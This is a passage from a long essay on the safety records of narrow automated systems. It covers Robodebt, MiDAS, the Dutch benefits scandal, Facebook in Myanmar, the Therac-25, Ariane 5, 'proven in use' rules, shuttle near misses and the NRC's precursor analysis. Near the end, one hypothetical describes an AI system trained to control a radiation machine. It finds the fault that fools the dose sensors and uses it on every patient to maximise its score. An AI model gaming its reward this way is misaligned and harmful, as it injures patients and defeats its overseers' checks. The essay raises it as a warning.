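Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which bases benefits on actual fortnightly income. The 2015 Cabinet proposal didn't mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was necessary. In 2017 the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, reported that the scheme's rules met the legal requirements. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues while they prepared the Cabinet proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared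 four other people.

Several members of an appeals tribunal canceled individual debts because averaging couldn't prove them, but the tribunal didn't publish those decisions and the department went on averaging. The practice ended in November 2019 because of two federal court cases and advice from the government's top legal adviser that averaging alone could not prove a debt. By then critics had been explaining the error in public for almost three years.

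The Royal Commission found that at least three known suicides resulted from the scheme and was "confident that these were not the only tragedies of the kind", according to the BBC's *Robodebt*. Officials may have reviewed a person's case after their death, but neither department responded to the deaths by reviewing the whole scheme (AAP News' *minister officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm*).

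A much larger figure of 2,030 deaths often appears online. McCutchan's *No evidence to show Robodebt caused more than 2,000 deaths* traces it to a count of people who died of any cause between July 2016 and October 2018 after receiving one of the scheme's 925,000 first letters. The agency did not record causes of death. Even a count of suicides would be hard to interpret. Australia had about 6,500 suicides in that period, and at the national rate there would have been roughly 240 among 925,000 people without the scheme. Robodebt probably caused more than three deaths, but nobody knows how many more.

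### Michigan and the Netherlands

Michigan made a very similar mistake with MiDAS, a computer system its unemployment agency began using in October 2013. MiDAS could spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks and treat the resulting mismatch as fraud. It sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer checked, and treated a failure to reply as a reason to find against them. The penalty could be four times the amount in dispute.

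The state later reviewed about 62,800 fraud findings from the system's first two years. The computer had made about 40,200 of them alone, and 85% of those were wrong. Where staff had been involved, 44% were wrong. (The often quoted figure of 93% comes from an earlier, partial review.) In all, about 44,000 findings were false. Human involvement seems to have helped, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. Even so, a check that leaves 44% of fraud findings wrong is very poor.

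In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of cheating on childcare benefits. The government has recognized more than 40,000 parents as victims. Officials often demanded a whole year's benefit back over a small paperwork mistake, so some families owed tens of thousands of euros. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

Software had a smaller part in the Dutch case. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The scores determined which applicants officials examined, and the officials then decided what to demand, so it is hard to give an error rate comparable to Michigan's. The model also can't have caused all of the scandal, which began years before the model was in use.

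### Facebook's ranking in Myanmar

Recommendation algorithms are the most disputed case. A program that decides which posts to show each user is narrow because it has one task, and autonomous because it does that task billions of times without anyone's approval. In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing and expulsion against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. UN investigators considered 10,000 deaths a conservative estimate, and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh.

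Hatred of the Rohingya spread widely on Facebook before and during the military's campaign against them, and some of it came from fake accounts run by the military. The head of the UN investigation said in 2018 that social media had played a "determining role". Facebook accepted that year that it had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence. This evidence doesn't show how much the ranking algorithm contributed, because Facebook also had very few moderators who could read Burmese, and users could share posts with each other regardless of the algorithm. Amnesty International argued in 2022 that the algorithm had actively amplified the hatred, which is plausible because it favored posts people reacted to.

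Measuring how much the algorithm contributed would require knowing how far the same posts would have spread without it and which killings would then not have happened. The closest experiment was in the United States in 2020, when researchers working with Facebook's owner gave some users a chronological feed for three months. Those users saw more political and untrustworthy posts but fewer uncivil ones, and their political attitudes did not measurably change. This is weak evidence about Myanmar, because the users' friends still had ranked feeds and the United States was not on the brink of ethnic cleansing.

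If the algorithm was responsible for 1% of 10,000 deaths, it would reach the threshold of 100. But nobody has shown that its share was 1%, or that it was zero. Myanmar should therefore count as unresolved rather than as part of a clean record.

### Is a large total enough?

Robodebt's false debts averaged about A$4,100 a person, and many of the people who received them were poor. For them, a debt that size can mean selling a car or going without food, so the dollar total probably understates the harm. But if a bank's software wrongly charged 100 million customers $10 each, hardly anyone would call it a catastrophe, even though the total would be $1 billion. Deciding whether a harm is catastrophic therefore requires considering the loss to each person as well as the total.

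That the government could refund the money is a fair argument against calling Robodebt a catastrophe. But refunds reverse the harm only if someone admits the mistake while repayment can still help. After the Flash Crash, exchanges canceled the worst trades the same evening. Australia's refunds began years after the first debts, and they couldn't restore lives or undo years of anxiety.

Many people also expect a catastrophe to be sudden. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who takes an existential catastrophe to be "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". Such a catastrophe ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Kasirzadeh calls the risk of abrupt events like this decisive and contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible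 collapse. She notes that her argument also holds for narrower systems with extreme abilities.

Robodebt came nowhere near existential harm, and a large number of victims isn't enough to make a case accumulative in Kasirzadeh's sense. The harms would also have to weaken institutions in ways that made later harms worse. There are hints of this in Robodebt, where officials misled the Ombudsman, ministers then cited his report against critics, and people who relied on the state learned that it might invent a debt against them. But Australia's courts still stopped the scheme, and a new government set up the Royal Commission. The fall of the Dutch cabinet can also be read either as damage to an institution or as evidence that parliament still worked. Kasirzadeh supports her hypothesis mainly with a thought experiment set in 2040, so these cases are better treated as examples of how such a process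 might start than as evidence that it has started.

Government policy made the Robodebt debts wrong, but automation let the agency raise so many of them. Whiteford argues that Robodebt differs from most policy failures because it did not result from mistakes in design or implementation. The software did what officials wanted, which was unlawful. The agency also used a related method, income apportionment, where the law didn't permit it (Parliament of Australia's *Miscalculation*), which suggests that the misreading of the law went beyond one computer system. Without automation, officers would have had to contact each person and employer, and could not have opened 800,000 cases in a year. Lavender similarly let an army apply its permissions to thousands more people.

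### Robodebt against the threshold

As conventional software, Robodebt would fall outside the strict liability bill anyway, but the bill's definition of catastrophic harm is still a useful test.

| Test | Harm from Robodebt | Would it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 deaths | At least three known suicides | Not on the evidence |
| Substantial physical injury or illness to 500 people | Many reports of anxiety and depression, but no count | Only if mental illness qualifies |
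| Significant disruption of critical infrastructure | Great distress, but the benefits system kept running | Probably not |
| More than $1 billion in property damage | About US$1.3 billion in false debts over more than four years, of which about US$550 million was collected | Probably not |

Property damage normally means harm to things, such as a burned building. Someone who pays a false debt has lost money, which lawyers usually call economic loss. The Australian victims sued for repayment and for damages for economic loss and distress. A court could interpret the bill more broadly, but the twelve-month limit would still apply. At the exchange rates of the time, about three-quarters of all the false debts would have had to fall within one year to exceed US$1 billion. If only the money collected counts, the total for the whole scheme is less than that.

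The illness test is the most likely to be met. It requires only about one in 870 of the people with false debts to have become seriously ill within a year. If the word "physical" applies to illness as well as injury, depression may not count. In its summary of the bill, the Future of Life Institute mentions only "serious injury", which suggests the drafters had bodily harm in mind.

### What this changes

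The 737 MAX and NotPetya already contradict the claim that no narrow autonomous system has caused a catastrophe. Counting Robodebt would add a case that involved no weapon, attacker or malfunction. Its central calculation was simple division, so the system's narrow task and modest ability did not protect people from harm.

Even if Robodebt doesn't count as a narrow-AI catastrophe, it is a reason to distrust a record with no known catastrophes. People learn of a plane crash within hours, but in mid-2017 someone listing safe automated systems could have included Robodebt and cited the Ombudsman's report in support. Similar schemes may be running now, with victims who each think they are the only one to have received a mistaken letter. Years without a known catastrophe are therefore much better evidence about crashes than about harms spread over many people.

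The two Australian settlements also show what victims must prove under fault-based liability. In 2021 Murphy approved the first, for A$112 million, and saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission then uncovered more evidence, lawyers appealed, and the victims won the further A$475 million. Few people harmed by a company's software can expect a royal commission to uncover the evidence they need.

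The model bill's strict liability would spare victims that task only when the harm is catastrophic, so purely financial losses would probably stay under ordinary law with or without a safe harbor for narrow systems. For such losses, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended different protections: a clear way to have an automated decision reviewed, publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them, and a body with the power to audit the systems.

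## Therac-25 and Ariane 5: safe records that did not carry over

Robodebt looked safe for a while because nobody was counting its errors. Even an accurate record can mislead if something around the system changes afterward. This happened with the Therac-25, a radiation machine, in the 1980s and with the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Both reused software from an earlier model, where it had done much the same narrow task and caused no known accident. But the Therac-25's maker had removed a safeguard, and Ariane 5 flew a different path from the earlier rocket.

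### A radiation machine without its interlocks

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a government-owned company, built the Therac-25 to treat tumors with either an electron beam or X-rays. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the machine's history from lawsuits and regulators' files. To make X-rays, the machine fired a beam about 100 times stronger than the one used for electron treatment at a target, and a filter then absorbed much of the radiation. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each kind of treatment. If the beam was set for X-rays while the turntable was set for electrons, the patient would get a massive overdose.

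The previous model, the Therac-20, also had both modes. AECL and a French partner had built it by adding a computer to a machine that could work without one, so it kept the mechanical interlocks and separate circuits that could hold the beam off. For the Therac-25, AECL reused some of the older software but decided not to duplicate all the hardware protection. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL left out programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion and did not justify the figure.

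The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also relied on the Therac-25's resemblance to older machines. It required only a notification before sale, in which a maker has to show that its device is substantially equivalent in safety and effectiveness to one already on the market.

At a cancer center in Tyler, Texas, the Therac-25 treated more than 500 patients over two years without a serious accident. On March 21, 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. Practice had made her fast, and she fixed the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen within eight seconds. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software checked for changes only at the start, so the turntable moved to the electron position while the beam stayed set for X-rays.

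The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual didn't explain, and a dose far below the one the operator had requested. The machine often paused for harmless reasons, so she pressed the key to proceed. She couldn't see or hear the patient, because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. He had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up from the table when the beam hit him again. Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads; the prescribed dose was 180. He died five months later. Three weeks after this accident, the same fault fatally injured another patient.

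The two years without an overdose at Tyler were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If each of the 500 patients had 20 treatments, the record was still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as one overdose in about 3,300 treatments. The risk was also probably growing, because the fault appeared only when someone edited the treatment settings quickly, and the operator was getting faster.

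The eleven Therac-25 machines gave massive overdoses to six people between June 1985 and January 1987, three of whom died of complications. The last overdose, in Yakima, Washington, came from a different software fault. An AECL manager said the hardware and software changes planned after Tyler would have prevented it, but AECL hadn't installed them yet.

### The blown fuses in Chicago

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation center in Chicago, checked whether his Therac-20 had the same fault. Its fuses and breakers tended to blow up to three times a week when a new class of students began using it, and then might not blow again for months. Borger found that the students' unusual ways of editing set off the same software error as in Tyler, but his machine's protective circuits kept the beam off.

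The Therac-20's record was accurate, but the fault had injured nobody only because the protective circuits kept working. Counting blown fuses would have shown that something was often going wrong. Anyone planning to remove a safeguard needs to know how often it has been triggered, and why.

AECL continued to cite a good record after the accidents began. It blamed a July 1985 overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, on a faulty switch, although it couldn't reproduce the failure. It then changed the design and claimed this made the machine safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. When the Yakima hospital reported a strange burn the following winter, AECL replied that the machine couldn't have caused it and that there had apparently been no similar injuries. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the claimed improvement was one reason the staff hadn't suspected the machine.

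Another medical physicist thought the field had grown complacent because accelerators had an excellent record, and wrote that "we have been spoiled by this success". The lawsuits did little to explain what had gone wrong inside AECL. In one, which ended in a settlement, the lawyers couldn't get any information from the company about the background of the one programmer who had written the software. Under fault-based liability, a victim may need that kind of information as evidence.

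### A rocket on a faster path

On June 4, 1996, Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software in the units that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. The units' design was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

One part of the software aligned the sensors before launch. On earlier Ariane rockets, it kept running for a while after lift-off, although its results were meaningless by then. This let crews restart a countdown interrupted in its last seconds without waiting at least 45 minutes. Crews had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it. The board presumed engineers kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

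The program converted a value that depended on horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can't hold a number above 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables that might be too large to convert, but they protected only four, to limit the computer's workload. They thought physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the other three small enough. The value that depended on speed did stay small enough on Ariane 4. But Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast, and the value exceeded the limit about 30 seconds after lift-off.

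The software shut down the unit, which is reasonable when the fault is a random hardware failure and a backup is available. Ariane 5 had a backup, but it ran the same software and had failed for the same reason a twentieth of a second earlier. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. The uncrewed rocket veered off course, broke up and was destroyed by its self-destruct system.

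More Ariane 4 flights couldn't have revealed this fault, because on that rocket's path the number never got near the limit. A hundred more successes would have lowered the zero-event bound for Ariane 4 without making Ariane 5 any safer. The Therac-20's record at least contained warnings, because its fault kept blowing fuses.

A test could have revealed the fault, and simulations after the accident reproduced it using the actual flight path. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the specification for these units. In 1992 they also decided to simulate the units in the full system tests, partly because they considered the real ones already qualified. The board wrote that there was "a definite risk" in assuming that previous use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment.

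Narrowness didn't prevent either failure, because the software failed while doing nearly the same task as before. Leveson (2017) argues in *The Therac-25* that software is safe or unsafe only in a particular context, and found that overconfidence in reused software was still common thirty years after the overdoses.

### When engineers accept "proven in use"

Safety engineers have a formal test for whether a component's past record can be used as evidence of its safety. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as shutting down a chemical plant. It normally requires makers to follow strict development methods, but a component can also qualify as "proven in use" based on its operating history. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) calls the requirements for this "very demanding". Users need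 records of operating hours and software versions, failure data that separate dangerous failures from safe ones, and evidence that the new application is "clearly comparable" to the old one.

Under the IEC's 2005 explanation, which the automation company Omron reproduces on a support page, the conditions of the new use must be the same as those of the earlier use or "sufficiently close". If they differ at all, analysis and testing must show that hidden faults are unlikely enough. Even under this looser wording, a system with a good history still has to follow the rules on how it must behave when it detects a fault.

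Ladkin (2013) argues in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"* that such wording is too lax, using an invented example. A maker installs a hundred temperature sensors at intervals over a year, and together they run for about half a million hours without a dangerous failure. In the plants that use them, extreme heat occurs only when something goes wrong, and the plant then shuts down, which restarts the sensor's software. A new customer's plant gets that hot for a few hours every day. An assessor accepts the sensor because the heat is within its specification. But the maker has changed some chips, and the new ones produce more errors in the heat. The errors fill a log that had never filled before, and the sensor fails about every two weeks, although its safety rating allows only one failure in more than ten years.

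A later specification for reused software, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), is much stricter. The combinations of inputs, sequences and timing expected in the new use must have occurred in the old one "with the same relative frequency". The hardware and the pattern of demands must be identical in both uses. Even then, software can qualify only for the two lowest of the standard's four safety levels.

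The higher levels would be hard to support anyway, even with a long record. The lowest level allows one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 failure-free hours, by the formula for driverless cars. The highest level allows one in 100 million hours. Showing that would take 300 million failure-free hours, or a thousand devices running continuously for 34 years.

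Both cases would fail the 2016 test, because Ariane 5 produced values that had never occurred on Ariane 4, and the Therac-25 had different hardware from the Therac-20. They might have passed the looser test, since the people who reused the software presumably thought the conditions were similar enough.

Suppliers have also cited past records to argue that their software is suitable for nuclear power. In *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, Loebl (2013) recalls studying a company's claim that its software was suitable for new American reactors because it had run for decades without a failure.

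The IEC is now revising the standard. The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). Voting on the part with a revised annex on "proven in use" closed on November 13, 2026 (IEC, 2026). A draft from Britain's standards body, BSI, sorts AI software into classes and, for one class, adds requirements from a separate specification.

### From old automation to superhuman narrow AI

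Suppose the grid program from the first section has run in one district for twenty years without incident, and its owners replace it with an AI system that is far better than any person at the same task. How much of the old record applies to the new system depends on what else changes.

If the new system is much faster, the old record is still useful evidence about circuit breakers that can act in time, but much weaker evidence about operators. The owners could check how long each intervention in the old record took. Knight Capital's staff, for example, needed 45 minutes to stop their router, so their success would not show that staff could stop a system that could do the same damage in 45 seconds. This problem isn't unique to AI, since the first Therac-25 overdose at Tyler took less than a second.

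A system with greater reach can do more harm at the same error rate. Twenty years without a serious blackout in one district give a zero-event bound of 3/20 per year, an upper limit of about one blackout every seven years. People might tolerate that risk in a district but not across a whole country. Even if the error rate carries over, the district's record gives little reassurance about the size of the harm. The error rate may also change, because a system that controls the whole grid changes the conditions it then has to respond to, as the fund's program did in the Flash Crash.

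Opacity makes it harder to tell when a safety record has stopped applying. Ariane's engineers could list the seven variables at risk, although they misjudged one. There is no such list for a large neural network. If it takes in camera images or thousands of sensor readings, nearly every exact combination of inputs will be new, so its maker has to decide which differences matter. The IEC's 2016 specification warns that the "proven in use" test can be difficult even when the input is as simple as a clock signal. A record can still be good evidence when the software is opaque, as Waymo's crash figures are for driving in its five cities. But a record of hand-written code is much poorer evidence about a learned replacement, since the two may fail on entirely different inputs.

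Running more copies of a system can improve the evidence, because experience builds up faster, but it also makes rare conditions common. Suppose a dangerous combination of settings occurs on each machine about once in a million days. Eleven machines, the number of Therac-25s, would meet it about once in 250 years, while a million copies would meet it about once a day. If these failures happen one at a time, a record from a few copies helps predict how many there will be. That record is nearly useless for predicting a failure that hits every copy at once, as on Ariane 5, where the backup failed along with the unit it was supposed to replace.

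The old record is least useful when the new system can find actions that its designers did not foresee. An AI system could be trained to control a Therac-25's settings, with a reward for destroying tumors and a penalty for the radiation dose the machine measures. The fault behind the Tyler accidents would give it an excellent score, because the concentrated beam overwhelmed the dose sensors and produced a low reading. Human operators triggered that fault only rarely and by accident, but a system that searched for high scores might find it and use it on every patient, while still doing nothing except radiation treatment.

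Such a system would also fail the IEC's test, since an action nobody has tried has no past frequency. Owners often buy a superhuman system for its unexpected solutions, so they can't easily make the old record apply by limiting the system to what the old program did.

### Limits that don't depend on ability

A new system that fails the "proven in use" test may still be safe, but its maker has to provide other evidence, such as analysis and tests under the new conditions. No really new technology could pass the strict version of the test, and plenty of new technology turns out to be safer than what it replaces.

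More capable systems may also make fewer ordinary errors, as Waymo's cars apparently do. A better grid program might prevent many small blackouts, and that could outweigh a slightly higher risk of a large one. But fewer everyday errors can tempt owners to remove safeguards. Leveson writes that many engineers trust software so much that they remove the hardware protections that were common before it, as AECL did.

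Some limits hold no matter how capable the system is. If a radiation machine can't produce the stronger beam, no software can make it give the overdose that killed the Tyler patients. A Molniya drone's battery limits its range no matter how well the drone recognizes targets. Engineers can measure limits like these directly, so they don't need a long safety record to establish them.

Limited permissions can work in a similar way, but only if something enforces them, and nothing enforced Knight Capital's account limit. The software that enforces them can have flaws, and a system that is very good at finding flaws might get around it. People can also extend a system's permissions when it performs well. Permissions are therefore a weaker limit than a battery or a beam that can't exceed a certain strength.

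Ariane 5 showed that even physical limits need checking again when the equipment changes. The inquiry board recommended making all restrictions on the use of such equipment explicit to reviewers. Stating the highest horizontal speed the software could handle would have shown, before launch, that the software didn't fit the new rocket.

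## Near misses at NASA and in nuclear power

The Therac-20's blown fuses were near misses, events that could have become serious accidents but didn't. NASA recorded many near misses before it lost the space shuttles *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003, but managers took them as signs that a shuttle could survive the damage. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instead treats near misses at American reactors as evidence of risk, and calculates how close each one came to an accident.

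### Damaged seals before *Challenger*

Each space shuttle launched with two solid-fuel boosters built in sections, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints against the hot gas inside. The design did not allow for any damage to these rings, but after some flights engineers found that gas had eroded the rubber or leaked past it. NASA reviewed the damage and kept flying. On January 28, 1986, a joint on one of *Challenger*'s boosters failed in cold weather. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

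The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger disaster. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he explains how officials persuaded themselves to accept damage to the O-rings. On one earlier flight, gas had eroded a third of a ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman compares this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. Such a bridge has no safety factor, because the beam shouldn't have cracked.

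NASA also had a formula for predicting the erosion, but it was a curve fitted to scattered data, and some measurements were twice what it predicted. Feynman compared the reliance on earlier flights to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

Before the Challenger disaster, seven shuttle flights returned safely with damage at the type of joint that later failed. If we treat these flights as independent trials, we can't rule out at 95% confidence that each damaged flight had a one-in-three chance of disaster. Someone playing Russian roulette with a six-shooter and spinning the cylinder before each pull has a 28% chance of surviving seven pulls.

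The undamaged flights mattered too. According to the commission, all four launches with seals at 63°F or colder had damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer argued against flying in the cold. But the participants in that discussion compared temperatures only among the damaged flights, where the pattern is hard to see.

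### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

A range safety officer counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that great care might bring the failure rate a little below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets had no crews, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be.

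*Challenger* was lost on the shuttle program's 25th flight. The 24 successes before it couldn't show whether the engineers or the managers were right about the risk, because the chance of such a run was 79% at the engineers' rate and almost 100% at the managers' rate. Feynman looked instead at problems that fell short of disaster. Engineers had seen plenty of these, but should have seen very few if the risk was really 1 in 100,000.

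NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68, before retiring the fleet in 2011. Two losses are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19. Even the low end of that range is about 180 times the managers' estimate.

Feynman also found that NASA had changed what counted as a failure. In civil aviation, the FAA counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. When cracks kept appearing in the shuttle's engines, NASA began to count only blades that broke completely, and by that definition no engine had failed.

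### Normalization of deviance

Richard Feynman thought NASA had either deliberately misled Congress and the public or lacked common sense, according to *Panelist Feynman raps NASA* (*The Christian Science Monitor*, June 1986). In her 1996 book on the Challenger launch decision, the sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation, which she called the normalization of deviance. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an organization coming to accept a degraded state as normal because nothing bad visibly follows.

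This can happen without anyone lying or breaking a rule. Engineers find damage that the design doesn't allow. They review it, give reasons why the shuttle survived, and approve the next flight. When similar damage appears again, they compare it with the damage they have already accepted instead of with the original design. After several rounds, they expect damage that once worried them.

NASA lost *Columbia* through much the same process, involving a different part. Its specifications didn't allow debris from the external fuel tank to hit the shuttle, but insulating foam came off on at least 65 of the 79 flights for which NASA had usable pictures. The crews came home, and NASA increasingly treated foam damage as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a large piece hit one of the boosters, and NASA kept launching. On January 16, 2003, a piece from the same part of the tank struck *Columbia*'s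 left wing and damaged it badly. The shuttle broke up during reentry on February 1, killing all seven people aboard.

By then NASA had had 17 years to learn from *Challenger*, so knowing about this process is not enough to prevent it. The US Army's growing trust in the Patriot after 1991 is probably another example.

All this is easier to see in hindsight. A machine as complicated as the shuttle produces many anomalies, most of which never kill anyone, and NASA could not have run the program if it had stopped flying after each one. It therefore needed to rank the anomalies by danger, which its reviews did badly.

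### How people judge a lucky escape

*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) reports experiments that bear on whether this problem is specific to NASA or common to people generally. In the first, students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and both significantly higher than the one whose mission failed. The near miss differed from the failure only by luck, so participants were giving the manager credit for luck.

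In a later experiment, Dillon and Tinsley showed two groups the same failure data and gave one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. People who knew about the near misses were more inclined to choose the riskier option, because the risk felt smaller to them. The missions in these experiments were imaginary, but the result fits how NASA's managers handled real missions.

Near misses can also make people more cautious. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied hazards such as hurricanes and deep-water drilling. People took more risks after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that didn't happen, but took more precautions if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

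### What a safe return is worth

Both readings have some logic, and a small calculation shows how to weigh them. Suppose a sound design produces damaged seals on one flight in 100, and a seriously flawed design on one flight in three. Suppose also that a damaged seal destroys the shuttle one time in 1,000 if the design is sound and one time in ten if it is flawed.

The chance that a flight comes home with damaged seals is then:

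- about 0.01 × 0.999, or 1%, if the design is sound;
- about 0.33 × 0.9, or 30%, if the design is flawed.

Seeing such a flight should therefore multiply our odds that the design is flawed by about 30. The safe return is mild evidence against a flaw, because a flawed design makes it somewhat less likely, but the damage is much stronger evidence for one.

A near miss is more reassuring when a safeguard worked as designed. Each blown fuse on the Therac-20 was decent evidence that its protective circuits worked and that the machine needed them. The eroded O-rings gave no such reassurance, because when gas eroded a third of a ring's radius on an earlier shuttle flight, nobody fully understood why the damage went no deeper.

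### From a fault to a probability

The NRC analyzes a near miss by starting from the defenses that remained. An expert group recommended in 1978 that the agency analyze such events systematically, and it set up a program to do so in 1979. The idea gained urgency after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, when a relief valve stuck open, operators misread the situation and about half of the reactor's core melted. Eighteen months earlier, a relief valve at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, had opened nine times and then stuck. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) lists that event as a serious near miss.

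Nuclear plants must report certain faults and shutdowns. Analysts discard the minor ones and enter each of the others into a computer model of the plant where it happened. They mark the equipment that actually failed as failed, give everything else its usual chance of failing, and calculate the probability that the core would have been damaged. If a fault existed for months without triggering anything, they calculate how much it raised that probability over that time. An event is called a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

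According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), analysts started with 165 reports for 2024 and dropped 141 in the first screening. They identified ten precursors, nine from the reports and one from an inspection.

### Davis-Besse, 2002

The most serious precursor of the past 30 years was also at Davis-Besse. In early 2002, workers found that leaking coolant, which contains boric acid, had eaten a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the hole went through 165 mm of carbon steel, leaving 6.35 mm of stainless steel. This lining against corrosion held back the reactor's pressure, although it wasn't designed to do so alone.

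Two other faults turned up later that year. If a reactor leaks badly, emergency pumps first draw water from a tank, then recirculate what has collected in a sump at the bottom of the building. At Davis-Besse, loose paint and insulation could have clogged the sump's screen, and debris could have wrecked the high-pressure pumps.

The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) covers the year before the discovery. The main paths to core damage are below, with rounded figures.

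| What starts the accident | Chance in the year | What else has to go wrong | Chance of core damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large leak | 0.03 | The sump fails (0.2) and operators can't recover it (0.8) | 0.0048 |
| Medium leak | 0.015 | Operators don't cool the reactor fast enough (0.06), and the damaged pumps fail (assumed certain) | 0.0009 |
| Medium leak | 0.015 | The sump fails (0.03) and operators can't recover it (0.5) | 0.0002 |
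| Small leak | 0.17 | Operators don't start cooling the reactor (0.001), and the damaged pumps fail (assumed certain) | 0.0002 |

These add up to about 0.006, or one chance in 170, which was roughly 100 times the plant's normal risk for a year. The NRC estimated that the hole alone would have added about 0.0006, and the sump or the pumps alone only a few millionths, so someone reviewing each fault separately would have missed most of the danger.

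The inputs are partly judgment. To estimate the chance of a leak, the analysts asked experts how big the hole might have been a year earlier and how fast it could have grown, then compared the possible hole sizes with the strength of the metal. Other reasonable assumptions gave results from about 0.002 to 0.03, all above the threshold for a significant precursor. Knowing only that the lid held would not have given the analysts an estimate.

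### Adding up accidents that didn't happen

If each precursor counts as a fraction of an accident, adding the fractions gives the expected number of accidents. The NRC's list has 28 significant precursors between June 1973 and January 1979. The highest value, 0.4, went to a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which started when an engineer used a candle to look for air leaks. A 1978 failure of the instrument power supply at Rancho Seco in California got 0.3. The values add up to about 0.9, so on these estimates the industry should have expected roughly one core-damage accident. It had one, at Three Mile Island, two months after the last event on that part of the list.

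We shouldn't make too much of this striking match, because analysts calculated the values after they knew about Three Mile Island, and two events supply most of the total. The later figures are perhaps more useful. The 21 significant precursors since the accident add up to only about 0.11, and none has occurred since 2002. American commercial plants had one accident by the spring of 1979 and have had none since, which is too few to show how much the risk fell.

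The method can also give a more precise estimate than the zero-event bound. American reactors ran for about 1,250 reactor-years from 1993 to 2004 without core damage. By that bound, the clean record alone can't rule out a rate of about one accident per 400 reactor-years. The core-damage probabilities of the three significant precursors in that period add up to 0.011, and Reyes (2005), in *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, puts them at 27% of the total risk from all precursors. The total is then about 0.04 expected accidents, or one per 30,000 reactor-years, which is the same order of magnitude as the estimates in the plants' own risk studies.

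The extra information comes from failures of pumps, valves and generators, which happen often enough in tests and ordinary use for engineers to measure how reliable these parts are, even though core damage almost never happens.

### What the sums leave out

Reyes warns that the totals can count some risks twice and miss others, and says the NRC mainly uses them to look for trends. In the decade to 2024, two of the 74 precursors made up about 65% of the total risk, so a single missed event could greatly change the result.

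A bigger problem is that analysts can only calculate the risk of accidents they have thought of. About 26% of the precursors from 1993 to 2004 involved a trigger or type of failure that the plant's own risk study had not explicitly modeled. In late 2001, for example, the NRC let the Davis-Besse plant put off an inspection for about six weeks. The known danger was that a cracked nozzle might shoot out of the lid, but nobody had expected a hole in the lid. The later analysis gives an added risk from the nozzle danger alone of about 0.00005 for a full year, 1/120 of the figure with all the faults included.

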